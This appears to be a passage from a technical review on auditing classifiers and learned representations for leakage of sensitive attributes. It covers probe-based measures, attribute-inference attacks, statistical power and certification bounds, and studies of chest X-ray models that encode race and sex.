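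$$\text{AUROC}_{\max}=\alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{\sqrt2}\right)+2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{2\sqrt2}\right)+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

If 30 per cent of inputs carry a marker, even a very large D gives only 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755. Hai and Li prove that, under these assumptions, nonlinear probes cannot exceed this limit either.

Hai and Li tested the formula on their six language models (four sizes of GPT-2, BERT and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) and four attributes. For each attribute they wrote 680 marked sentences and 680 unmarked ones in the same contexts. When every sentence carried a marker, the AUROC rounded to 1.000 in all 24 combinations of model and attribute, even though their values of D were very different. Any D above 4 gives an AUROC of more than 0.997, so a perfect score on matched sentences cannot be used to rank models. With 30 per cent marked and 300 sentences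 in total, the AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.73. They attribute the shortfall from 0.755 to fitting the probe on a small sample.

Hai and Li also predicted the AUROC at nine values of α from the D measured on marked sentences alone. The typical error was 0.015, and the largest was 0.048, for gender in BERT. This test is weaker than it looks, because the curve hardly depends on D at such large separations. They also labelled the unmarked sentences at random, which guaranteed that those sentences were uninformative. When they made the labels partly follow occupational stereotypes, the AUROC for gender levelled off between 0.64 and 0.69 as markers became rare, whereas with random labels it had fallen towards 0.5.

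### No signal or too little data

A probe result near 0.5 can mean that the representation contains nothing about the attribute, or that the audit was too small to find it. If scores are unrelated to the attribute, the AUROC measured on n₁ and n₀ held-out people varies around 0.5 with standard deviation

$$\sigma_0=\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1n_0}}$$

With 50 people in each group, σ₀ is 0.058, so the auditor's score of 0.55 on a hundred sentences is less than one standard deviation above chance.

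Suppose the auditor accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real signal. The true AUROC then has to exceed 0.5 by about 2.5 σ₀. Combined with the formula for the best AUROC, this gives the smallest share of marked inputs that an audit can detect. For n held-out inputs divided equally between the groups, when the signal is weak, Hai and Li derive

$$\alpha^*\approx\frac{2.05\,(z_{1-\delta}+z_{1-\gamma})}{D\sqrt{n}}$$

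Here δ is the false-alarm rate, 1 − γ is the chance of detection, and each z is the matching point on a standard normal curve. With the auditor's choices, the two z values add up to 2.49. The table below applies the same reasoning to a separation of 2, without the weak-signal approximation.

| Share of inputs with a marker | Best possible AUROC | Held-out inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.74 | about 40 |
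| 20% | 0.60 | about 210 |
| 10% | 0.55 | about 790 |
| 5% | 0.53 | about 3,100 |

These numbers are for the best possible probe. In Hai and Li's simulations, trained probes needed a share of marked inputs 2 to 2.5 times as large as the threshold, equivalent to needing roughly four to six times as many inputs. A larger D helps only up to about 6. Beyond that, an audit with 300 held-out inputs still needs at least 5 or 6 per cent of them marked to have a 50 per cent chance of detecting anything.

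In their procedure, the auditor counts the marked inputs, chooses the smallest D that would matter, and uses this calculation to find the required sample size before training a probe. If the available sample is smaller, the auditor should report the result as "underpowered" rather than "unbiased". If the sample is large enough and the probe finds no signal, the auditor can report that a signal of the chosen size is unlikely. X-rays have no marker words to count, but every image shows the patient's body, so a hospital auditing for sex could set α to 1 and choose only D.

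The formula for σ₀ holds for a single held-out set. Many auditors instead use cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves once as the test set, and repeat it with several random splits. Hai and Li ran this procedure on pure noise. Treating five repeats as independent evidence produced false alarms 22 to 37 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent. Multiplying σ₀ by 1.4 brought the rate below 5 per cent, but this correction roughly doubles the required sample. More flexible probes did worse in small audits. Across 72 settings with 300 sentences each, the linear probe detected the attribute in 69, a small neural network in 53 and a kernel support vector machine in 46.

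### More than two groups, and continuous attributes

An attribute with k values has k − 1 independent differences between group means. A classifier gives all the groups the same average score only if its weights are orthogonal to all of these differences. Merging groups can hide a gap. For example, if three groups have average scores of 4, 3 and 5, and the last two are equally large, the first group and the other two combined both average 4.

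For a continuous attribute such as age, the covariance between each entry and the attribute replaces the mean difference. The dot product of these covariances with w is the covariance between score and age. For models that predict behaviour from brain connections, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* follows Haufe and colleagues in reporting each connection's covariance with the predicted value instead of the models' weights. A covariance of zero rules out only a linear trend. If the youngest and oldest patients both score high and the middle-aged score low, the covariance can be zero even though the score carries a good deal of information about age. Comparing average scores across age bands would reveal that pattern.

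### Keeping people and templates together

If one patient has five X-rays and a random split puts four in the training set and one in the test set, a probe can learn to associate that patient's pacemaker or curved spine with their recorded sex, and use this to classify the test image. Its test accuracy would then overstate its accuracy on new patients. All images of one person should therefore be on the same side of the split, and sample-size calculations should count people rather than images.

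Templates cause the same problem in text. When splitting their data, Hai and Li kept all sentences with the same context together, including both members of a pair. Random splits would have raised their AUROC by at most 0.011, but they had used every context equally for both groups, so the context alone did not reveal the group. Ordinary text is not balanced in this way. Repeated inputs also make the significance test unreliable. When Hai and Li drew more sentences than their pool contained, so some appeared twice, even the corrected test gave false positives 12 per cent of the time.

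### Probes that pick up correlated features

A probe for sex may partly measure a feature correlated with sex. This is expected when the correlated feature improves the probe's accuracy, but Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that it can also happen when the attribute's own features already allow perfect accuracy.

Suppose x₁ reflects sex and x₂ reflects effusion. Two women lie at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two men at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The boundary x₁ = 0 separates the sexes, and the nearest patients are 1 unit from it. With weights (1, 1), all four patients are 1.41 units from the boundary. A support vector machine maximizes the margin, so it gives effusion as much weight as sex. Kumar and colleagues show that the classifier uses the task feature whenever that feature also separates the groups among the points nearest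 the original boundary. On separable data, logistic regression converges to the same relative weights if trained long enough. The difference between the group means is (4, 0), which has no effusion component because x₂ averages zero in both groups.

The mean difference also picks up effusion if one sex has it more often. An estimate of leakage should include this effect, because the triage service can use any feature that differs between men and women. But a researcher who wants to know whether the network represents sex itself has to separate sex from effusion.

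To detect the problem, Kumar and colleagues use people who do not fit the correlation. If effusion is more common in men, these are women with effusion and men without it. The auditor compares the probe's accuracy on these people with that of a clean probe, which cannot use the correlation because it was trained only on people with the same diagnosis. The spuriousness score is the proportional difference between the two accuracies. If the clean probe is right for 90 per cent of these people and the ordinary probe for 63 per cent, the score is 0.3. In an experiment on synthetic text, Kumar and colleagues repeatedly trained a probe and removed the direction it found. The later probes' scores rose close to 1, which means those probes relied almost entirely on the wrong features.

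Such a probe can also fail on new data. Hai and Li selected training sentences so that gender correlated with whether the sentence described a profession or a character trait, then tested the probe on balanced sentences. Its AUROC fell from 0.70 when the training data had no correlation to 0.62 when the correlation was strong, though each figure comes from a single draw of the data.

An auditor can also train a simple classifier on the suspected features alone and use it as a baseline. *How Language Models Choose Sides* did this with surface properties of its prompts. Its best probe scored 0.97, only 17 percentage points above the baseline, which had no access to the model. A hospital could build a similar baseline by predicting sex from age, ward and scanner type.

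## Testing what the scores and decisions reveal

A hospital that releases only scores can measure the leak without estimating Δ. It trains an attacker (a model that predicts sex from the score alone) on patients whose sex is on record, then tests it on other patients. The test needs neither the weights nor the representation, so it works for any classifier, linear or not. It can also find leaks that a comparison of averages misses, as in the earlier example where every man scored 4 and the women scored 5 or 2. *Dikaios* (2022) proposes such attacks for auditing classifiers trained to treat groups alike.

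### Setting up the attack

The attacker should get exactly what the recipient gets, since a score can reveal more than the decision computed from it. Aalmoes and colleagues measured the difference on four datasets. They trained neural networks to predict income from US census records, reoffending from the records of Florida defendants (COMPAS), heavy use of medical services from patient records (MEPS), and whether a person is over 35 from photographs of faces (LFW). None of the networks received race or sex as an input. The table gives the attackers' balanced accuracy, which would be 50 per cent for blind guessing.

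| Dataset and attribute | From the decision | From the score, cut-off 0.5 | From the score, adapted cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, race | 56% | 50% | 61% |
| Census, sex | 58% | 56% | 68% |
| COMPAS, race | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| COMPAS, sex | 57% | 50% | 57% |
| MEPS, race | 53% | 52% | 60% |
| MEPS, sex | 55% | 55% | 62% |
| LFW, race | 61% | 50% | 61% |
| LFW, sex | 78% | 77% | 79% |

On the census and MEPS data, the attacker did 5 to 10 percentage points better with scores than with decisions. On the other two datasets, scores gave almost no advantage.

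The two score columns differ only in the attacker's cut-off. The attack model outputs a probability of belonging to a group, and earlier attacks guessed that group whenever the probability passed 0.5. With 90 per cent of people white, such an attacker labels everyone white and gets a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent. An auditor who used only that cut-off would have concluded that the census model did not leak race. Aalmoes and colleagues instead used the attacker's training records to choose the cut-off that best balanced correct and false identifications. If balanced accuracy is the goal, a simpler rule is to guess "woman" whenever the estimated probability that a patient is a woman exceeds the share of women among the patients.

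The attacker must also be flexible enough to find the pattern. Logistic regression on a single score can learn only a cut-off that separates women from men. If women scored at both extremes and men in the middle, it would miss much of the leak. A small neural network or a histogram could detect that pattern. The auditor can train several attackers and keep the one that does best on a validation set, but that set must be large enough to rank them reliably. When He and colleagues looked for signs of a chest tube in X-ray embeddings, comparing only patients with the same diagnosis, automatic selection sometimes picked logistic regression over a neural network. For one model, the selected attackers reached an AUROC of 0.65, while the neural network alone reached 0.73.

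An auditor has to split the data three ways, because a classifier's scores tend to be more extreme for the people it was trained on than for new people. Of the 30,940 census records, Aalmoes and colleagues used 24,752 to train the classifier, 4,950 to train the attacker and 1,238 to test the attacker. For COMPAS, they had only 247 records left for testing. About 81 per cent of the defendants were men, so the test set had about 47 women, and a balanced accuracy near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 4 points in a single run. Adding more members of the larger group improves the precision little, because the error comes mostly from the smaller group.

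An easy way to check the whole procedure is to shuffle the recorded sexes among the patients and run everything again, including the choice of attacker and cut-off. The attacker's accuracy should then be close to 50 per cent. If it isn't, the test has a fault, such as the same patient appearing in both the training and the test data. Repeating the shuffle many times also shows how far the accuracy can differ from 50 per cent by chance.

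### A formula for decisions

For a yes-or-no decision, nobody needs to train an attacker. Let r₁ be the share of women whom the hospital flags and r₀ the share of men. An attacker who sees only the flag has four possible rules: always guess "woman", always guess "man", guess "woman" for flagged patients and "man" for the rest, or do the reverse. The two constant rules have a balanced accuracy of one half. The third rule is right for a share r₁ of women and a share 1 − r₀ of men, so its balanced accuracy is

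$$\frac{r_1+(1-r_0)}{2}=\frac{1+(r_1-r_0)}{2}$$

Reversing the guesses changes the sign of the gap, and choosing among the rules at random only averages their accuracies. The best balanced accuracy is therefore

$$\frac{1+|r_1-r_0|}{2}$$

Aalmoes and colleagues prove this for any classifier and any data. The gap in positive rates is also the usual measure of how far decisions depart from demographic parity, so anyone who has audited the decisions for parity has already measured this leak.

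In the Gaussian model at a cosine of 0.5, women's scores centre on 0.5 and men's on −0.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the hospital flags everyone who scores above 0, it flags 69.1 per cent of women and 30.9 per cent of men, a gap of 38.2 points. The attack accuracy is 69.1 per cent. An attacker who saw the scores themselves could do no better, because the best guess depends only on the score's sign. At a threshold of 1.5, the hospital flags 15.9 per cent of women and 2.3 per cent of men, and the attack accuracy falls to 56.8 per cent.

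The higher threshold does not protect the flagged patients. If the hospital has as many women as men, 87 per cent of the patients it flags at a threshold of 1.5 are women, compared with 69 per cent at 0. An auditor should therefore report both the balanced accuracy and the make-up of the flagged group for every threshold in use.

The formula extends to outputs with more than two values. Suppose the hospital sends a colour: green for scores below 0, amber for 0 to 1.5 and red above 1.5. For each colour, the attacker guesses the sex in which that colour is more common. Adding up the larger of the two shares for each colour and halving the total gives the best balanced accuracy:

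$$\frac{0.691+0.533+0.159}{2}=0.691$$

Aalmoes and colleagues leave outputs with many values to future work because the number of possible rules grows quickly. But an attacker aiming for balanced accuracy doesn't need to search every rule, because they can choose the best guess for each value separately. When there are many values and few patients, the auditor should choose the guesses on one half of the sample and measure accuracy on the other. Otherwise chance differences between the groups will look like a leak.

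In the limiting case of a continuous score, any attack amounts to choosing a set of scores to label "woman". Its balanced accuracy is 50 per cent plus half the difference between two shares: the share of women whose scores fall in that set minus the share of men whose scores do. Every attack has a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent if and only if this difference is zero for every set, which means the score is independent of sex. Aalmoes and colleagues also prove this equivalence. One trained attacker that reaches only 50 per cent does not establish independence, because the equivalence requires that all possible attacks do so.

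They used these results to argue that training for demographic parity also protects privacy. They tried two training methods. Exponentiated gradient descent builds a random mixture of classifiers whose positive rates match across groups. Adversarial debiasing trains the classifier alongside a second network that predicts the attribute from the score, and rewards the classifier when those predictions are wrong. Both methods brought the attacks close to 50 per cent, and the protection held when the attacker's records and the classifier's came from different US states. Accuracy at the task fell, however, with exponentiated gradient descent lowering it by 15 per cent on the census data and 5 per cent on MEPS.

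### What could the recipient have guessed anyway?

Balanced accuracy corrects for unequal group sizes but not for the link between the attribute and the task. If effusion is present in 30 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women, predicting sex from the true diagnosis gives a balanced accuracy of (1 + 0.10)/2, or 55 per cent. A classifier that made no errors would leak exactly this much, and it would be odd to call that leak a fault in its weights.

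The same calculation shows why equalised odds limits this leak without removing it. Suppose the classifier flags a share h of sick patients and a share f of healthy ones, whatever their sex. The gap in positive rates between the sexes is then (h − f) times the difference in prevalence. With h = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the gap is 7 points and the attack accuracy is 53.5 per cent, slightly less than an attacker could achieve with the diagnosis itself. Aalmoes and colleagues prove that the leak vanishes under equalised odds only if the task label is unrelated to the attribute or the classifier is useless. For three of their datasets, they report how much the share of people with the positive label differs between groups. The difference ranges from 5 to 27 percentage points, so an attacker using only the true labels would infer the attribute with 52.5 to 63.5 per cent accuracy.

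Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt to build this baseline into an audit in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*. They studied models that name the objects or actions in photographs of people. To measure "dataset leakage", they trained an attacker to guess a person's gender from the correct labels for the image. To measure "model leakage", they trained another attacker on the model's outputs. Random errors make a model's outputs reveal less than the correct labels do, so they also flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the model, then measured dataset leakage again. They defined "bias amplification" as model leakage minus this adjusted dataset leakage.

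Their most striking result came from imSitu, a dataset of images labelled with actions such as cooking and lifting. They removed images until men and women appeared equally often with every action. Gender could then be predicted from the correct labels with only 54.0 per cent accuracy, or 53.2 per cent after the adjustment for errors. It could be predicted from the model's outputs with 74.8 per cent accuracy, barely less than the 76.9 per cent on the full, unbalanced data. Wang and colleagues suggest that models pick up unlabelled features. For example, if children appear more often in photographs of women and also in photographs of cooking, a model may use children as a sign of cooking even when the dataset shows as many men as women cooking.

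Part of the 21-point difference may come from the format of the outputs. The attacker on the dataset read yes-or-no labels, while the attacker on the model read a raw score for each action, which can carry far more information. Attacking the model's final labels would separate the effect of format from that of training. But 74.8 per cent is the relevant figure for someone who receives all the scores. Wang and colleagues treat it as a lower bound, since a better attacker might do better.

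Recipients often know more about a person than the label. Jayaraman and Evans (2022) argue in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* that an attack on a model counts as a privacy risk of that model only if it beats imputation, which means guessing the missing value from everything else the attacker knows. Their attackers knew everything in a person's record except one sensitive attribute. That attribute was one of the model's inputs, so an attacker could try each possible value and see which made the model most confident in the right answer.

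The attacks were tested on US census records and Texas hospital records, with two attributes in each. Three published or adapted attacks did worse than always guessing the most common value in three of the four settings. In the census data, guessing the most common race was right 78 per cent of the time, while two of the attacks were right 6 per cent of the time. The best attack reached 83 per cent, but it relied partly on imputation, which reached 82 per cent without the model.

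Access to the model mattered more when the attacker knew little about the population. In one experiment on hospital records, about 28 per cent of patients were Hispanic, and attackers picked the 100 patients they thought most likely to be Hispanic.

| Complete records the attacker had | Correct picks without the model | With the model's outputs | With the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
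| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

The model's outputs did not help an attacker who had 5,000 complete records, but they did help one who had only 50, because the model had captured information about the population that this attacker lacked. A triage service that knows the sex of a few hundred patients falls somewhere between these two cases.

To measure what the score adds, the hospital can train one attacker on everything else in the triage service's file, such as the ward and the date, and a second on the same data plus the score, then compare their accuracy on the same test patients. Comparing an attack with a baseline that uses only the diagnosis needs more care, because He et al. warn that the attack can be less accurate than the baseline even when the output still reveals the attribute among people with the same diagnosis.

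### Opposite verdicts on the same data

The result of an audit also depends on which attack the auditor tests. In *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, Tai (2026) ran several standard privacy tests on embeddings of electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Tai audited representations, but an auditor of scores faces the same choices. The table shows results for the BIOT model on a public set of recordings from 20 people.

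| Question | Result | Verdict from this test alone |
|---|---|---|
| Are neighbouring stretches of the raw signal near-copies? | No pair was | Safe |
| Can an attacker tell which recordings trained a classifier built on the embeddings? | AUROC 0.56 | Nearly safe |
| Can an attacker who holds other recordings of the same people tell whose this one is? | Right for 95% | Unsafe |
| Can an attacker recover the strength of different frequencies in the signals of new people? | Correlation about 0.48 above controls | Unsafe |

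The first test is weak because it checks for duplicates without attempting to reconstruct a signal from an embedding. The others are sound tests of different threats. Identifying a person requires earlier recordings of that person, so the 95 per cent figure applies to a service that stores embeddings of its enrolled users, and we can infer little from it about an outsider with no such archive. The same kind of identification succeeded only 20 per cent of the time with another EEG model on a different dataset, recorded from sleeping people.

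Testing a defence only for identification can miss leaks of other attributes. When Tai added heavy random noise to the BIOT embeddings, identification fell to 26 per cent, but the attacker's correlation with the frequency attributes was still 0.35 above the controls.

How the recordings were split into training and test data made nearly as much difference as the choice of test. When the same people appeared in both sets, the correlation was 0.86 above the controls, compared with about 0.48 for new people. One control replaced the embeddings with random numbers, and the other shuffled the real embeddings among the recordings. Both gave correlations near zero, so the attack was not just reproducing an average signal.

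Tai also trained an attacker to identify which of five sleep stages a person was in, and tested it on people who were not in its training data. It was right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for always guessing the most common stage. The gap was wider in balanced accuracy, which weights the five stages equally. The attacker scored 51 per cent and the constant guess 20 per cent.

The samples were small, with 13 people for training and 7 for testing in the main dataset. The attributes were signal properties and sleep stages, so the audit does not establish how well EEG embeddings reveal sex or a diagnosis. It does show that, before choosing a test, an auditor should specify what the attacker wants, what the attacker already has, and whether the targets are new people.

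### When a failed attack proves something

A successful attack proves that the output leaks, but an attack may fail only because the attacker was too simple or had too few records. Diaz and colleagues ask when a limited attacker's failure implies that every attacker would fail.

They again label the groups +1 and −1, and the attacker's loss is the average squared difference between its guess and the label. L is the lowest loss that any attacker could achieve. Guessing 0 every time gives a loss of 1, so if L is 1, the score reveals nothing. Nobody can measure L directly, so the auditor measures L̂, the lowest loss that a neural network with one hidden layer of k neurons can achieve on n records. If L̂ is close to 1, and L cannot be much lower than L̂, no attacker can do well.

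Their Theorem 1 bounds the difference. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\hat L-L\le \frac{C_2}{\sqrt{k}}+\frac{C_1}{k}+C_0\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The proof starts from the curve that gives the best possible guess for each score. A network with k neurons can only approximate this curve, which gives the two terms in k. That network's loss on n records also differs by chance from its loss on the whole population, which gives the term in n. The auditor's trained network has the lowest loss on the sample of any network of that size, so its loss there is no higher than that of the network that approximates the curve. The theorem requires both groups' scores to have smooth distributions that cover the same limited range. Diaz and colleagues point out that a hospital could meet these conditions by adding a little noise to the scores and cutting off the extremes.

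The constants C₀, C₁ and C₂ depend on the width of the score range and on how hard the curve is to copy. The Barron constant measures this difficulty. It is named after Andrew Barron, whose theorem on neural networks the proof uses. If the curve is written as a sum of waves, the constant is the total of each wave's size times its frequency. It is small for smooth, flat curves, which need few neurons, and large for steep or wiggly ones.

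In their Gaussian model, where μ is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the attribute direction, the best guess of the attribute from a score s is tanh(μs), and the Barron constant is μ. Multiplying each of the curve's waves by its frequency gives the waves of its slope, apart from a shift that doesn't change their size. For this curve, the slope's waves are all positive at s = 0, so none cancel and their sizes add up to the slope there, which is μ. A classifier nearly orthogonal to the attribute direction therefore leaves the attacker an almost flat curve, which a small network can copy well.

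Scores in the model range from −3 to 3, a width of 6. Putting these values into the theorem gives, for a cosine of zero or more,

$$\hat L-L\le \frac{24\mu}{\sqrt{k}}+\frac{36\mu^2}{k}+2(1+3\mu)^2\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Diaz and colleagues tested this bound on simulated data with 100,000 records, 1,000 neurons and δ = 0.01, for cosines from 0.01 to 0.1. They trained more than 500 networks from random starting points and kept the lowest loss. That loss was very close to the true minimum, and the guaranteed lower bound on L was 89 to 97 per cent of the measured loss.

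An attacker could still be fairly accurate when the loss is close to 1, so those percentages are less reassuring than they look. If the groups are of equal size and the best possible loss is L, no attacker's accuracy can exceed (1 + √(1 − L))/2. This bound gives the following figures.

| Cosine μ | Largest possible difference between L̂ and L | Guaranteed limit on any attacker's accuracy | Actual best accuracy |
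|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.028 | 58% | 50.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 67% | 54.0% |
| 1 | 1.10 | none | 84.1% |

At a cosine of 1, the three terms are 0.759, 0.036 and 0.307. They add up to 1.10, which is more than L's maximum, so the bound rules out nothing. It stops being informative once the cosine reaches about two-thirds. It is also weak for audits of ordinary size. With 1,000 records instead of 100,000 and a cosine of 0.1, the limit on accuracy rises to 82 per cent.

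A more basic problem is that calculating the bound requires μ, which the audit is meant to find. Someone who knew that the Gaussian model held and that the cosine was 0.1 could calculate the leak from the formula without running an attack. Outside the model, the auditor needs the Barron constant of an unknown curve, and Diaz and colleagues say they know of no way to find the curve that gives the smallest constant. The theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss on the sample, which is hard to guarantee. If training stops short, L̂ is too high and the audit makes the classifier look safer than it is. The result is more useful as an explanation of why near-orthogonal classifiers are easier to certify than as a certificate a hospital could issue.

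Decisions are easier to certify. For an output with a fixed list of possible values, a second theorem by Diaz and colleagues bounds the difference by

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The theorem's bound has no Barron constant, because an attacker can store a separate guess for each value. But for yes-or-no decisions, a confidence interval for the gap in positive rates gives a much tighter limit. Suppose the hospital flags 10 per cent of 500 women and 10 per cent of 500 men. The theorem limits every attacker to an accuracy of 72 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence. The ordinary 99 per cent interval for the gap runs from about −5 to +5 points, which limits balanced accuracy to about 52 per cent.

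A hospital that wants a guarantee for scores could round them into ten bands, for example, before sending them out. The second theorem would then apply without assuming that the scores follow bell curves. With 100,000 patients, half of them women, and a measured loss close to 1, an attacker who sees only the band could guess a patient's sex with an accuracy of at most about 57 per cent.

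## Whether a trained classifier uses what is encoded: audits of chest X-ray models

Training gives weight to any feature that improves the prediction of a diagnosis, even one that helps only because it reflects a patient's sex.

### Why training turns the weights towards an attribute

Suppose a representation has two entries, x₁ and x₂. Being a woman raises x₁ by 2, effusion raises x₂ by 2, and both entries vary at random with a standard deviation of 1. Half the patients in the training data have effusion. Women make up 80 per cent of the patients with effusion and 20 per cent of those without it.

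A classifier could predict effusion from x₂ alone. In these data, though, a high x₁ suggests a woman, and a woman probably has effusion, so x₁ improves the prediction. Fisher's discriminant gives the weight it receives. The two groups are now the sick and the healthy. Because the entries are uncorrelated within each group, each weight is the difference in means divided by the within-group variance. On x₁ the sick average 1.6 and the healthy 0.4, a difference of 1.2. The variance is 1 from the random noise plus 0.64 from the mixture of men and women. On x₂ the difference is 2 and the variance is 1. The weights are therefore proportional to

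$$\left(\frac{1.2}{1.64},\ \frac{2}{1}\right)\approx(0.73,\ 2)$$

Patients who differ only in sex differ along the direction (1, 0), and the cosine between that direction and the weights is 0.34. If women made up half of each group, x₁ would get no weight and the cosine would be 0.

| Women among the sick | Women among the healthy | Weights | Cosine with the effect of sex | AUROC for effusion | Sick women missed | Sick men missed |
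|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | (0, 2) | 0 | 0.921 | 16% | 16% |
| 60% | 40% | (0.20, 2) | 0.10 | 0.923 | 14% | 19% |
| 80% | 20% | (0.73, 2) | 0.34 | 0.940 | 10% | 28% |

The last two columns assume a threshold halfway between the average scores of the sick and the healthy. In every row, x₁ alone separates women from men with an AUROC of 0.92. The weight on x₁ therefore depends on how strongly sex and effusion are correlated in the training data, even when sex is equally easy to read.

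In the bottom row, the classifier misses sick men almost three times as often as sick women. Yet its AUROC for effusion is 0.91 for both sexes, so an auditor who compared only AUROCs would see no difference. Sex shifts the scores of sick and healthy women by the same amount, so it doesn't change how well the classifier ranks women against each other.

In the bottom row, Δ is (2, 1.2), which differs from the direction (1, 0) because more of the women are ill and so their average x₂ is also higher. A classifier that used only x₂ would still give women higher average scores. Putting weight on x₁ adds a difference between men and women who have the same diagnosis.

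### Reading race from an X-ray

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists generally believe is almost impossible. On chest X-rays, the networks reached AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99, including on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data.

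Gichoya and colleagues could not find out what the networks were detecting. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, from the patients' diagnoses at most 0.61, and from age, sex, disease and body build together 0.65. Networks could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could no longer recognize them as X-rays. In the preprint, *Reading Race* (2021), networks given only one-ninth of each image distinguished white patients from the others with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.88, depending on which ninth was used.

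These networks learned race because the researchers trained them to. In another experiment in the preprint, they trained a DenseNet-121 to detect disease and then probed its frozen features for race. The AUROC was 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.86 for Black patients and 0.84 for white patients.

From this they inferred that disease classifiers use race. Glocker and colleagues quote the preprint as concluding that such models are likely to learn cues related to race "and incorporate these cues in their decision making". The journal version argues that AI models "appear to make use of this capability to produce different health outcomes". It bases this argument on the networks' ability to recognise race and on earlier reports that disease classifiers perform unequally across racial groups, and acknowledges that the study established no new disparities.

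The experiment could not have tested whether the disease classifier uses the information it encodes, because the researchers discarded the classifier's final layer before they trained the probe. The weights in that layer determine which features affect the classifier's output.

### What a successful probe leaves open

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) replied in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, arguing that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that a classifier uses an attribute. As in the earlier example of coloured shapes, a probe fails if the features contain nothing about race. But it succeeds whether the disease weights are orthogonal to race or partly aligned with it, because the probe learns its own weights.

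Glocker and colleagues repeated the probe on the same patients with several networks. One was trained to detect disease using data from all patients, and another using data from white patients only. Two others had no training on medical images. One of these was trained to classify everyday photographs from ImageNet, and the other was untrained, with random weights. These are the AUROCs for race on Stanford's CheXpert dataset.

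| Network supplying the features | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detection, white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs did as well as the disease networks, so the probe's success cannot show that disease training taught a network to recognise race. Even random transformations of an X-ray preserve some information about it. Probes for sex gave AUROCs above 0.90 on the photograph network and on both disease networks. (For sex, the second disease network had learned from men only.)

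These controls do not settle whether a classifier uses race, because it can do so whether its features come from medical images or photographs. To investigate further, Glocker and colleagues compared features and scores between groups. They resampled the test set so that racial groups matched in size, age and disease prevalence. Then they used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the features vary most, and compared groups along each direction with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which tests whether two distributions are the same.

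In the disease network, the first principal component separated sick patients from healthy ones. Of the four comparisons of race and sex along this component, only the difference between Asian and Black patients was significant. In a second network, trained to predict disease, sex and race together, sex dominated the first component, disease the second, and race the third and fourth. Principal components are orthogonal, so this pattern suggests that disease and the two attributes occupied largely separate directions. Training on sex and race hardly changed the AUROC for disease, which suggests that sex and race added little to disease detection.

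Principal components give only indirect evidence of whether a classifier uses an attribute, because the classifier's weights need not align with any component. A linear probe can also recover an attribute that isn't visible in the largest components. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* found no clear pattern by sex in plots of the first two principal components of embeddings from MedImageInsight, a medical image model, but a linear probe predicted sex from the same embeddings with an AUROC of 0.98.

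The scores are better evidence. In the disease network, the effusion scores of Black patients differed significantly from those of white and Asian patients, even after the resampling, while the scores of men and women did not differ significantly. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the disease models use race, but warn that their methods may miss weak associations. The difference in effusion scores means that the output depends on race to some extent, but does not show which features are responsible.

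Their error rates also show roughly how much the decisions reveal about race. On the original CheXpert test set, the classifier flagged about 44 per cent of white patients and 34 per cent of Black patients for effusion. By the earlier formula for decisions, an attacker could tell these two groups apart from the flag with a balanced accuracy of about 55 per cent. The true diagnosis would give 54 per cent, because effusion was more common among the white patients. On MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from a Boston hospital, the figures are about 56 per cent for the flag and 55 per cent for the diagnosis. A hospital that released only these decisions would reveal far less about race than one that released the features.

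*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) applied the same tests to a proprietary foundation model, a large network that supplies features for many tasks, and found more differences between groups. The model had learned from more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. Across the first three components, which mainly captured disease, 10 of 12 comparisons by sex and race were significant, against 4 of 12 for the ordinary disease network. Classifiers built on the foundation model also had larger performance gaps. Whether the classifier was linear or one of two small neural networks, its performance at detecting effusion, measured as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, was 10.7 to 11.6 per cent lower for Black patients than the average across groups. The study did not remove sex or race from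 the features, so it cannot establish that the differences in features caused the performance gaps.

### Removing one attribute at a time

Some later work still linked encoding to unfair performance. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found age, race and sex in the features of disease models for X-rays, eyes and skin, under the heading "Algorithmic encoding of attributes leads to fairness gaps". *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and their written reports. A probe on its features identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78, while three radiologists did little better than chance. Yang and colleagues suggest this encoding could explain why the model misses disease more often in some groups.

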